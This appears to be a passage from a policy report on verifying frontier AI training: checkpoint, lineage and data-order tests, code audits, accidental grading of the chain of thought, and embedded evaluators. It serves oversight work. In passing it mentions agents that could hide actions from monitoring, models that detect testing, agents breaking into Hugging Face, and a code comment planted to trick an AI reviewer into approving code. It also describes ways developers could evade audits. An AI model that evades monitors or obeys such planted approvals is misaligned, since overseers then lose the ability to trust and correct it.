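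Whether these instruments can detect the undeclared run depends on where the prover trained the secret model. If it used monitored chips that it had declared for inference, the tests for hidden training apply directly. If it used chips that already had permission to train, the verifier would learn nothing new from an alarm for "training". A data-centre meter has the same problem, because it would also pick up the rhythm of permitted runs. A prover that used chips at a secret site would avoid all of these instruments.

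Comparing the current with declared work seems the most promising way to apply these measurements to permitted designs, because the declared work could itself be a training run. The verifier would record the current while watching the prover run the declared code on the monitored chips, then look for departures from that recording during the rest of training. Kimpson's declared work was only inference and idle time, so those results don't show whether the method can distinguish one training design from another. A small first experiment could train a model with and without a looped block on one server, fit the monitor to the permitted version, and test whether it flags the other.

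## What the finished weights reveal

After training ends, a verifier can no longer measure the run's power draw or record its network traffic, and may have only a checkpoint and the program that runs it. The verifier can learn most of the model's architecture from those files, but much less about how the developer trained it.

### Reading a checkpoint

A checkpoint stores the weights in named tables called tensors. Their shapes give the number and width of the layers, the vocabulary size and the total number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has separate tensors for each expert, so a verifier can easily confirm that the model in the running example is dense.

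The tensors don't show how often the program uses them. The looped model stores the same 60 layers as the declared one. To find the loop, the verifier has to run the program on a short text and list every operation in order. This list, the computation graph, would contain 120 layer passes instead of 60.

A prover could hand over a different program that runs the looped block only once, so the verifier should check that the weights perform as well with that program as they do for the prover's customers.

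Trained weights can also contain evidence of the architecture. In most modern networks, a residual connection adds each layer's input to its output. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiplied the matrices that lead into and out of each layer, and found that training with this connection strengthens the diagonal of the product. This pattern let them pair up all the matrices of a 24-layer network correctly. In a similar network without the connection, they got 3% right, no better than chance. It is unclear whether a loop leaves a comparable pattern.

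### Whether two models share an origin

Developers usually keep adjusting a model after its main training run. This changes its hash, so the verifier needs another way to confirm that the model came from the inspected run.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models were trained independently. The test uses the fact that a layer's hidden units (the values it computes internally) have no natural order, so swapping two units along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Which unit ends up doing which job depends on the random starting weights. There is therefore no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models that started separately, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps the original's positions.

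The test has four steps:

1. Take the same weight matrix from both models, with one row per hidden unit, and measure how closely each row of one points in the same direction as each row of the other.
2. Find the one-to-one matching of rows with the highest total similarity.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between each row's position and its match's position, r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (h³ − h), where h is the number of units.
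4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would give a correlation at least that high, and combine the p-values from all layers.

For example, if four units match units 1, 2, 4 and 3, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs, and many were too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in its original training. The verifier can choose the rate of false alarms by setting a threshold. If the verifier treats only pairs with p-values below one in a million as related, about one in a million independent pairs will be wrongly flagged. As a control, the researchers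 trained two models on the same data, with different starting weights and data order. The p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82, so the test correctly found no link.

A prover could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, so the researchers built a more robust test for a common type of layer, which multiplies the outputs of two matrices unit by unit. Shuffling only one of the matrices would break the model. The test matches the units twice, once with each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no proven false-alarm rate, but on 141 independent pairs its results were distributed much as true p-values would be. It still recognised a fine-tuned model after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 layers of this type with a wider one trained from scratch to imitate it, though replacing all 32 at once would be a harder test.

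Converting a model to another architecture doesn't hide its origin if the developer reuses the weights. The robust test identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it cut the model down to make smaller ones. The simpler test showed that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a hybrid architecture, shared some weights with the transformer Mistral 7B. So if a prover added a forbidden module to an inspected model, the link between the original and the modified model would probably still be detectable.

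These tests require the weights of both models. Thakur and Khoury proposed a score that takes less computation, and it separated 21 related pairs of small language models from 24 unrelated pairs without error. However, the two models must have the same depth and width, and the verifier needs independently trained models of that shape for comparison. With seven of them, the lowest p-value the verifier can justify is 1/8. Nobody will train hundreds of frontier models to lower that limit, so the test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, which needs no models beyond the two being compared, seems more practical.

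### Hidden and false claims of descent

Simpler comparisons of weights are easier to defeat. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several such fingerprints, including two that work directly on the weights. After pruning, which removes parts of a model, one showed almost no similarity and the other scored below 0.58. Extensive fine-tuning also lowered both scores for some models. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, leaves a partial link to each, so the verifier has to decide how strong a link must be to count.

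Adding random noise to a model's weights does little to hide which model they came from. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) tested this on a Llama model. Noise that cut the model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 54% to 26%, close to guessing, lowered the paper's own similarity measure only from 1 to 0.992. Still, *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for scanning public models, warns that attacks have defeated fingerprints previously believed robust.

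A prover under inspection may instead want its model to look like a descendant of the compliant run. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers forged claims of this kind, in which an attacker presents a closely related model as another model's parent. But a prover may not need to forge anything. If it starts forbidden training from the inspected checkpoint, the resulting model will pass a lineage test because it really is a descendant. The verifier therefore also needs records of all training after that checkpoint.

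The tests also can't detect the undeclared run in the running example. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count a model as independent if it started from fresh weights, even if it learned from another model's text. Thakur and Khoury found that such models scored near zero.

### Whether a model learned from a given sequence of data

The memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues need checkpoints from during the run, because a model's memory of recent text soon fades. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that finished models retain a faint trace of the order of their data, tending to give slightly higher probabilities to texts that came later in training.

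The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between the log-probability the model gives each text and the text's position in the training order. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated model gives the same text removes some of the noise. The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. At a correlation of 0.01, reaching a p-value of 10^−8 takes about 315,000 texts, or 20 million tokens at 64 tokens per text.

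Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, which have 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases. In the three Pythia cases with the weakest evidence, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model, raising its loss on the original training data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

The test also revealed what looks like a false declaration. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset without duplicates. But the test gave a p-value of 10^−60 for the version with duplicates, which strongly suggests that the documentation is wrong. This is probably an innocent mistake, but a verifier could catch a deliberate false declaration in the same way.

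Further training weakens the trace. After OLMo had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the researchers needed 64 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10^−10. For a later version, trained on another 2,300 billion tokens, they needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10^−4.

The verifier needs the ordered training data but only query access to the model. If the prover doesn't supply the model's probabilities, the verifier can estimate them from text answers. To protect its data, the prover could disclose only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

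The test assumes an honest developer who suspects someone else of using its model. A dishonest developer describing its own run could sort texts by the probabilities its finished model gives them, then claim it trained on them in that order. The verifier should therefore accept only a random order that the developer committed to before training. Even then, the test can't show that the developer declared all the text it trained on.

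### Traces of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. RL left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, left 6–15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and a stricter definition of "unchanged", and found 36–92% for RL and 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

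The two ranges don't overlap in either study, but a verifier can't rely on the difference. Most of these models use a 16-bit format in which a change of a few tenths of a percent to a weight can disappear in rounding. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that the pattern largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. The result also depends on what counts as a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, ignores any change smaller than 1% of the normal spread of the weights in a tensor. By that standard, neither of its two RL runs changed any weights.

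Mukherjee and colleagues also saw the pattern when developers had a model write many answers and then fine-tuned it on the best ones. They think the main cause is training on text similar to what the model would write anyway. The pattern therefore can't distinguish this workaround from ordinary RL, though it could help enforce a rule that treats the workaround as RL.

A cap on RL's share of computation is harder to check. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two models through 960 steps of RL and found that most of the weight change came in the first 200 to 400. A prover could therefore do much more RL without moving the weights much further. All these comparisons also require the checkpoint from just before RL began.

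In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights in three ways, using the same data, to look for differences between the methods. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, mostly affected one set of attention matrices. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers had more effect on the layers that process each position separately. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed little. However, these results come from a single starting model. The amount of data also affects the same measure, so a verifier might confuse a different method with a longer run.

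The forbidden grader would be even harder to detect from the weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. If which weights change depends mainly on the starting model, the pattern of changes probably reveals little about what the grader read.

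### The optimiser and distillation

None of these tests identifies the optimiser. A checkpoint saved for resuming training may include Adam's running averages, but a prover can delete them without affecting the finished model.

Another approach is to train a program on the weights of many models with known histories. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a program that estimates the mixture of data a small model learned from and finds which weights fine-tuning changed. It made half as many errors in finding the changed weights as earlier programs of its kind. Applying this approach to frontier models would be difficult because there are few of them and developers keep the models' histories secret.

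Distillation leaves some evidence in a model's answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the first tokens of answers from 13 models with those from DeepSeek-V3. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Llama-based model distilled from a DeepSeek model scored 0.10 higher for agreement with DeepSeek-V3 than a comparable Llama model did. However, across the whole group, shared training data from the same developer had a stronger effect on agreement. Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. In the running example, the verifier also has no answers from the secret model to compare.

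### Matching the served model to the audited one

MIRI suggests running evaluations in a trusted execution environment and requiring the same code and weights there as in deployment, to stop a prover from serving a model other than the audited one. Scher expects it to be hard to get chips to attest which model they are running, because the hardware and software are proprietary. He compares such controls to digital rights management (the locks on purchased films and software), which has a poor track record.

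Cankaya proposes network taps and checking clusters. The clusters could recompute recorded answers with the audited weights, so the verifier would not have to rely on the prover's chips. If the prover serves a compressed copy to save money, the verifier could repeat the compression on the audited weights and compare hashes.

A verifier with only a customer's access could use the data-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues. It should buy that access anonymously, because otherwise the prover could send the verifier's queries to the audited model. The test can connect the served model to the inspected run, but a version with forbidden training added later might still pass.

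### Unexplained gains in capability

A model might also perform much better than its declared design and computation suggest. In the running example, the looped block or the secret teacher could cause such a gain. Scher proposes testing models for such gains under an agreement that restricts both computing power and research. The tests would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development.

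He treats a gain as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it. A permitted improvement in the training data could produce the same gain as a forbidden architecture. The verifier could then re-run more segments of the declared run and ask where its data came from.

A normal score doesn't clear the prover either. Scher notes that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and current evaluations can't reliably correct for this. The verifier also can't test a model that the prover keeps secret.

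## Inspecting training code and records

A finished model contains almost no trace of what its grader read, but the developer's files probably record it. They include the template that assembled the grader's input, the code that defined the layers, the settings for each launch, and often the messages in which engineers discussed their choices. A verifier who can read these files can compare them directly with the wording of a rule. However, the developer may have run something other than the code it hands over, and competent readers may disagree about whether that code implements a permitted design.

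### An audit from request to finding

The auditor should ask for specific records, because a prover can answer a vague request with thousands of pages that settle nothing. For the running example, the list would include at least the following. (A job scheduler is the program that assigns work to a cluster's chips.)

| Record | What it contains | What the auditor looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code repository, with its history | Every version of the model and training code, with dates and names | A layer that runs more than once |
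| Configuration files | Number of layers, learning rate, list of RL tasks | A setting that repeats a block |
| Reward code and templates | The programs that score answers, and the text that grader models receive | The chain of thought in a grader's input |
| Experiment logs | Loss, speed and chip use; results of small trial runs | Unexpectedly slow training; trials of a looped block |
| Job scheduler records | Which command ran on which chips, when, and with which software | Launches that differ from the declared code |
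| Design documents and messages | Reasons for choices, reports of faults | Discussion of either violation |

The prover hashes the whole collection before the auditor asks any questions. The auditor then matches the scheduler's jobs with the stages in the declaration. A run that lasts months uses many versions of the code, so the auditor has to know which version each stage used.

To find the looped block, the auditor reads the function that passes a text through the layers and checks how many times it calls each layer. The number of repeats may come from a configuration file or from the launch command, so the auditor needs the settings as they stood after every override.

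The auditor can separately check the training speed in the experiment logs. Suppose the declared model has 500 billion weights and trains on 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of full speed and the usual six operations per weight per token, the chips would process about 2.7 million tokens a second. The loop doubles the work per token, so the log would show only about 1.3 million. If the prover blames a slow cluster, the auditor can look up how fast the developer's other models trained on the same chips.

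A developer is unlikely to put a looped block into a frontier run without first trying it on small models, so the logs of trial runs matter too. Scher notes that researchers often leave a paper trail, because research is difficult and writing down their ideas and experiments helps them.

To find the forbidden grader, the auditor traces the scores that the optimiser used back to the text that the grader scored. A developer may have hundreds of RL tasks, each with its own scoring code, so reading all of it would be slow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests two quicker checks. A person can read a random sample of the exact inputs that graders received. A program can take recorded answers, change only the chain of thought, and test whether the score changes.

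The second check is easy to automate, but it detects only graders that respond to the change. A grader might receive the chain of thought and almost never use it. The rule in the running example forbids giving the grader the chain of thought at all, so the grader's inputs are better evidence.

Interviews can lead the auditor to files that the request missed. The auditor might ask the engineer who wrote a template to explain one recorded example line by line, then ask someone who maintains the cluster the same questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff. Scher suggests that an AI researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. But the researcher would still have no protection from the home country, and an employee of a state laboratory is unlikely to confess in front of one of its officials.

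In the finding, the auditor should give the evidence for each term of the rule and list what they couldn't check. In the running example, they might report that one template passed the chain of thought to the grader for 5,000 of the 20,000 RL steps, and identify the code version and the jobs that used it. The prover should have a chance to reply before the verifier decides what the breach means, because developers have done this by accident.

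### Developers that graded the chain of thought by accident

A technical error exposed the chain of thought to Anthropic's reward code in about 8% of the training episodes (attempts at a task) of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a Redwood Research post. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A comment under the post quotes Anthropic as tracing the error to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

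A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The chain of thought of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. An inspector would have found the exposure in Opus 4 by reading the code, but would have needed interviews or documents to establish that nobody had broken an instruction.

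Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error if the reader knew what to look for. The sampling formula for training segments supports this.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

A program could search 30,000 inputs, too many to read by hand, for the chain of thought. Sampling each kind of task separately would also help, because an error confined to a few tasks may affect most episodes of those tasks. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few person-hours, and building a process to catch such errors before training a couple of person-weeks. That is little work for a frontier developer, though the estimates come from outsiders who were openly speculating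 about Anthropic's internal processes.

OpenAI found the same kind of error in its own training when it built an automated system to detect grading of the chain of thought and scanned past runs with it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at tasks) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is encouraging evidence for automated audits, although the errors were accidental and nobody had tried to disguise the records.

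In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. A verifier can accept that as OpenAI's intended method, but these cases show that a developer can train several models differently from how it intended without noticing. To confirm the statement, the verifier would need a sample of recorded grader inputs from every RL task.

OpenAI argued that the accidental grading had probably done little harm. The grader's scores hardly changed when it could see the chain of thought, and a measure of how well overseers can monitor the model stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but its reviewer wrote that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to persuade. OpenAI's post also left out how much RL the models had received, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer needed that number to judge whether even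 a slight effect on the scores could have changed the model. A verifier checking a state will have to assume that the state selected its evidence to persuade, so it needs access to the underlying records.

An auditor could also miss some graded reasoning even if the records show that every grader received only the final answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models don't strongly distinguish between the space for thinking and the space for answers, and sometimes reason in the answer. A grader that reads only answers would then score that reasoning too.

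### Connecting the code with the run

A prover could keep a clean repository for inspectors but run something else. The difference might be as small as a launch command that sets the number of repeats to four when the configuration file sets it to one.

Developers usually track their code with Git, a program that gives each version a hash computed from its files and from the hash of the version before. The latest hash therefore fixes the entire history. Git's dates prove little by themselves, however, since a prover can rewrite the history before anyone outside has a copy of the hash. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code, which it would record for later audits. With such a ledger, an auditor could connect the code to the run in four steps:

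1. The prover adds the repository's latest hash to the ledger every day and sends a copy to the verifier.
2. At each launch, the scheduler records the version of the code, the full command, the final settings, and a hash of the packaged software that it sends to the chips.
3. The auditor builds the software again from the version in the ledger and checks that it produces the same hash.
4. The auditor loads a recorded checkpoint, runs the rebuilt software for one segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

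The third step works only if building the same code twice gives exactly the same file, which the developer has to arrange in advance. The package must also include outside libraries, because a prover could hide the loop in a modified copy of a standard one. Files the program loads while it runs, such as grading templates, need their own hashes. Attested chips could sign the scheduler's records so the verifier wouldn't have to trust the prover's copy.

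The fourth step is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the scheduler's records. But a match connects the code only to the re-run segment, so each version of the code needs at least one match. If engineers changed the code 200 times during a run of 30,000 segments, re-running one segment for each version would repeat about 0.7% of the run. For the RL stage, the auditor would also have to re-run the grader on recorded answers.

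### Deciding whether the code follows the rule

The same computation can look different in two programs. A programmer could write the looped block as a loop that runs four times, or as 80 separately named layers that share 20 sets of weights. The second version looks like an ordinary deep transformer until the reader notices the shared weights.

Sometimes even the name of the architecture depends on how someone wrote it. In attention, a token's query is compared with the key of each earlier token to decide how much of that token's value to use. Ordinary attention passes these comparisons through exponentials and divides by their total. Suppose a developer removes both operations and uses the plain products. With one number for each quantity, a query of 4, keys of 2 and 1, and values of 3 and 5, the output is

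4 × 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 × 5 = 44.

Another program could keep a running total of key times value, which is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11, and multiply it by the query to get 44 again. The first program looks like a transformer, and the second looks like a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one token to the next. A whitelist that permits transformers and forbids recurrent networks would permit the first program and forbid the second, although both compute the same function.

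No procedure can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Training code is more limited than programs in general, but proving two versions equivalent can still be very hard. An auditor could run both on random text and compare the outputs. This would catch a difference that affects most inputs, but not one that depends on a rare condition, such as a line that turns the loop on only after step 10,000.

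A regulator could avoid much of this work by requiring a standard specification, like the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, that names the weights. The auditor would then compare the specification with the whitelist and re-run a segment of training to confirm that the specification matches the run. The regulator would reject some harmless designs that don't fit the form, but this seems better than asking inspectors to prove that unfamiliar code is equivalent to something familiar.

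Small edits can also have large effects. Removing the exponentials from attention takes a line or two. Changing a single word in a grading template may be enough to give the grader the whole output instead of just the answer.

A developer could get around the rule in the running example with a few more lines of code. The program could feed the last layer's output for one token into the first layer for the next token, in addition to the text. Every weight would still take part in processing every token, and each layer would still run once per token, as the rule requires. But information could pass through 60 layers for each of 1,000 tokens, or 60,000 layers in all, without appearing as text. This would slow pre-training, because chips could no longer process all the tokens of a text at once. A developer might therefore add it only for RL, where the model writes one token at a time anyway.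 An auditor who checks only the listed terms would pass this design, so the verifier should also report features that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

To enforce a ban on "novel" methods, the auditor also needs a dated baseline of existing methods. Published papers would be incomplete, since developers keep many of their methods secret. A technique could be five years old inside one company and unknown everywhere else. Each developer could instead seal a copy of its code on the day the agreement takes effect, and auditors could later check whether a disputed method was already in it. But this would favour developers with large stocks of secret methods, so their competitors would probably object.

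Scher also proposes that organisations register their research plans before starting, so that the reviewer has a description of what the code is supposed to do. If a forbidden method later turned up, either the reviewer had misclassified the plan or the developer had avoided registering it, which would leave the developer with few excuses. Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict where a line of research will lead.

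### Who reads the code

Reviewing the code of every large run makes sense even if some researchers work in secret. Scher imagines a group that invents a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster, then wants to train a model with it on a large, monitored one. Reviewers who check all training code on monitored clusters could catch the method at that stage.

That is a lot of code to read, and provers don't want inspectors to see it. Scher therefore proposes that an AI system screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations, along with experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only findings relevant to the rule, such as a new training algorithm in a file. According to MIRI, which employs Scher, people would need to look only when the system raised a concern.

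Scher has two reservations about AI reviewers. Outside inspectors have to confirm that the right review takes place every time it should. They also need to know that the reviewer is competent, that nobody can trick it into ignoring its instructions, and that it isn't trying to sabotage the verification. A prover could try to trick the reviewer with a code comment telling any AI that reads the file to approve it.

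A recent investigation supports the worry about competence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and another organisation had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they rated the judgement and reliability of these AI agents "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, added that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

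A verifier can measure how much an AI reviewer misses by hiding known violations in the code it reads. If the reviewer catches all of 59 planted violations, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of violations like those. But a determined prover will look for a kind of violation that the verifier didn't plant. So AI review is probably best used to choose which code people should read, with some code also selected at random. Choi and colleagues similarly used memorisation tests to choose which segments to re-run.

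Resident auditors could watch engineers make decisions instead of reconstructing those decisions from files. Scher cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in the building could ask about a surprising code change the same day, before people forget the details or coordinate their accounts.

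Scher thinks that having developers keep records and disclose them on request would be easier to introduce and probably more acceptable to developers, but would provide weaker evidence. The prover writes the records and may leave out the important ones. Inspectors can compare the records with things the prover can't easily hide, such as its products. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This would cost little, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary.

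Whistleblowers can report what the records omit. The engineer who added the chain of thought to a grading template knows about it even if the company has carefully edited its repository. Scher suggests modelling rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers in other countries and their families. MIRI regards whistleblower protection as an obvious first step because it needs no new technology. Whistleblowing would probably work better for the change to the grading template than for an accident like Anthropic's, which nobody could report because nobody had noticed it.

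These powers are also easy to abuse. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression, surveillance, or suppressing legitimate research. A regulator can reduce that risk by limiting auditors to the code and records of large runs.

### Legal powers

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the right to many of the documents needed for such an audit. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. They must also document the training data and the computation used.

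Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, to evaluate a model. The AI Office can also investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code".

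These powers would support much of the audit described above, but Article 92 concerns access to a model, and a provider could argue that its training code and old grader inputs are not part of the model. The Act also has no list of permitted architectures, so the Commission can check whether a provider documented its design accurately but not whether that design was allowed.

The American state laws focus on safety procedures. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise certain concerns. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety protocols and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but these would help verify a design only if the auditor could examine the training code.

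Federal investigators may obtain some records through consumer-protection law. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. But that investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so a training method would matter mainly if a company had misled people about it.

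### Access that developers grant voluntarily

For now, outsiders get the deepest access only if developers consent. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds them, and speak directly to staff. It adds that there are no standards yet for what information evaluators should receive.

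METR and Redwood Research had already tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. So two outsiders with access to the code could find serious problems within three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI removed.

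Anthropic has since gone further by starting to give a six-person METR team employee-like access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has company hardware and office space, and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

Press reports differ on whether METR, an outside evaluator, can examine the architecture of Anthropic's models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, lists model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says instead that Anthropic may redact "certain model architecture details" from publications. If NDTV is right, METR couldn't verify an architecture at all. Under CNA's version,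 METR could examine the design and publish only whether it matched the declaration, which would work well for verification.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, using sampled checkpoints and recorded attempts at tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert oversight and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

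Either team might come across a grader that reads the chain of thought, but it is neither team's job to compare the whole run with a declared method. METR had asked for more in October, when it wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee, including the training code, according to Mother Jones.

The restrictions on conversations would also weaken an audit. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees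 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research is allowed to disclose the refusal. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, and thezvi thinks this could discourage other employees from speaking.

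An auditor could also compare documents from OpenAI's internal safety reviews with the code and grader inputs from the same dates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. The company also evaluates during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

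The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, adds a promise of outside audits. The accord has four layers: controls during training and deployment, internal teams that check them, third-party auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board. Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the accord, the auditors are to assess whether the safety controls work, which they could do without checking which architecture or training method a company used.

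## Undeclared runs and combined systems

Even a complete audit of a declared run's files reveals nothing about a run on chips that the developer never reported. Re-execution, proofs, attested chips, network taps and power meters have the same limit, because a verifier can use them only on runs or chips it already knows about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the verifier's job into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declarations of work are accurate, that the declared work follows the rule, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. A prover that wants to break the rule will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. If the verifier would catch 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, a sensible prover will build a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of being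 caught.

### From the secret model to the declared one

In the running example, the prover adds text from the secret model to the declared run's training data, and a verifier who re-runs the declared steps finds nothing wrong. If the prover transferred the secret model's weights instead, the record would have a break at the start of the run or wherever the prover inserted them.

Generating the text takes much less compute than training the model that generates it. Suppose the secret model has 91 billion weights and took 10^24 FLOP to train. At two operations per weight per token, generating 100 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of the training compute. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed could do it in about a month, though generating text is usually less efficient than that. A verifier trying to find the secret project should therefore look mainly for the training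 run.

A rule requiring provers to declare the source of machine-written text could also require them to name the model and keep the random seeds. A checking cluster could then regenerate a sample of the text with the named model, and text from an undeclared model wouldn't match. The prover could still claim that a person wrote the text. Nobody seems to have tested a rule like this.

### Inventing a forbidden method

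A secret project may first need to develop its method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each, he used the original paper to add up the computation for every model trained in it and to estimate the speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little information for one or both figures.

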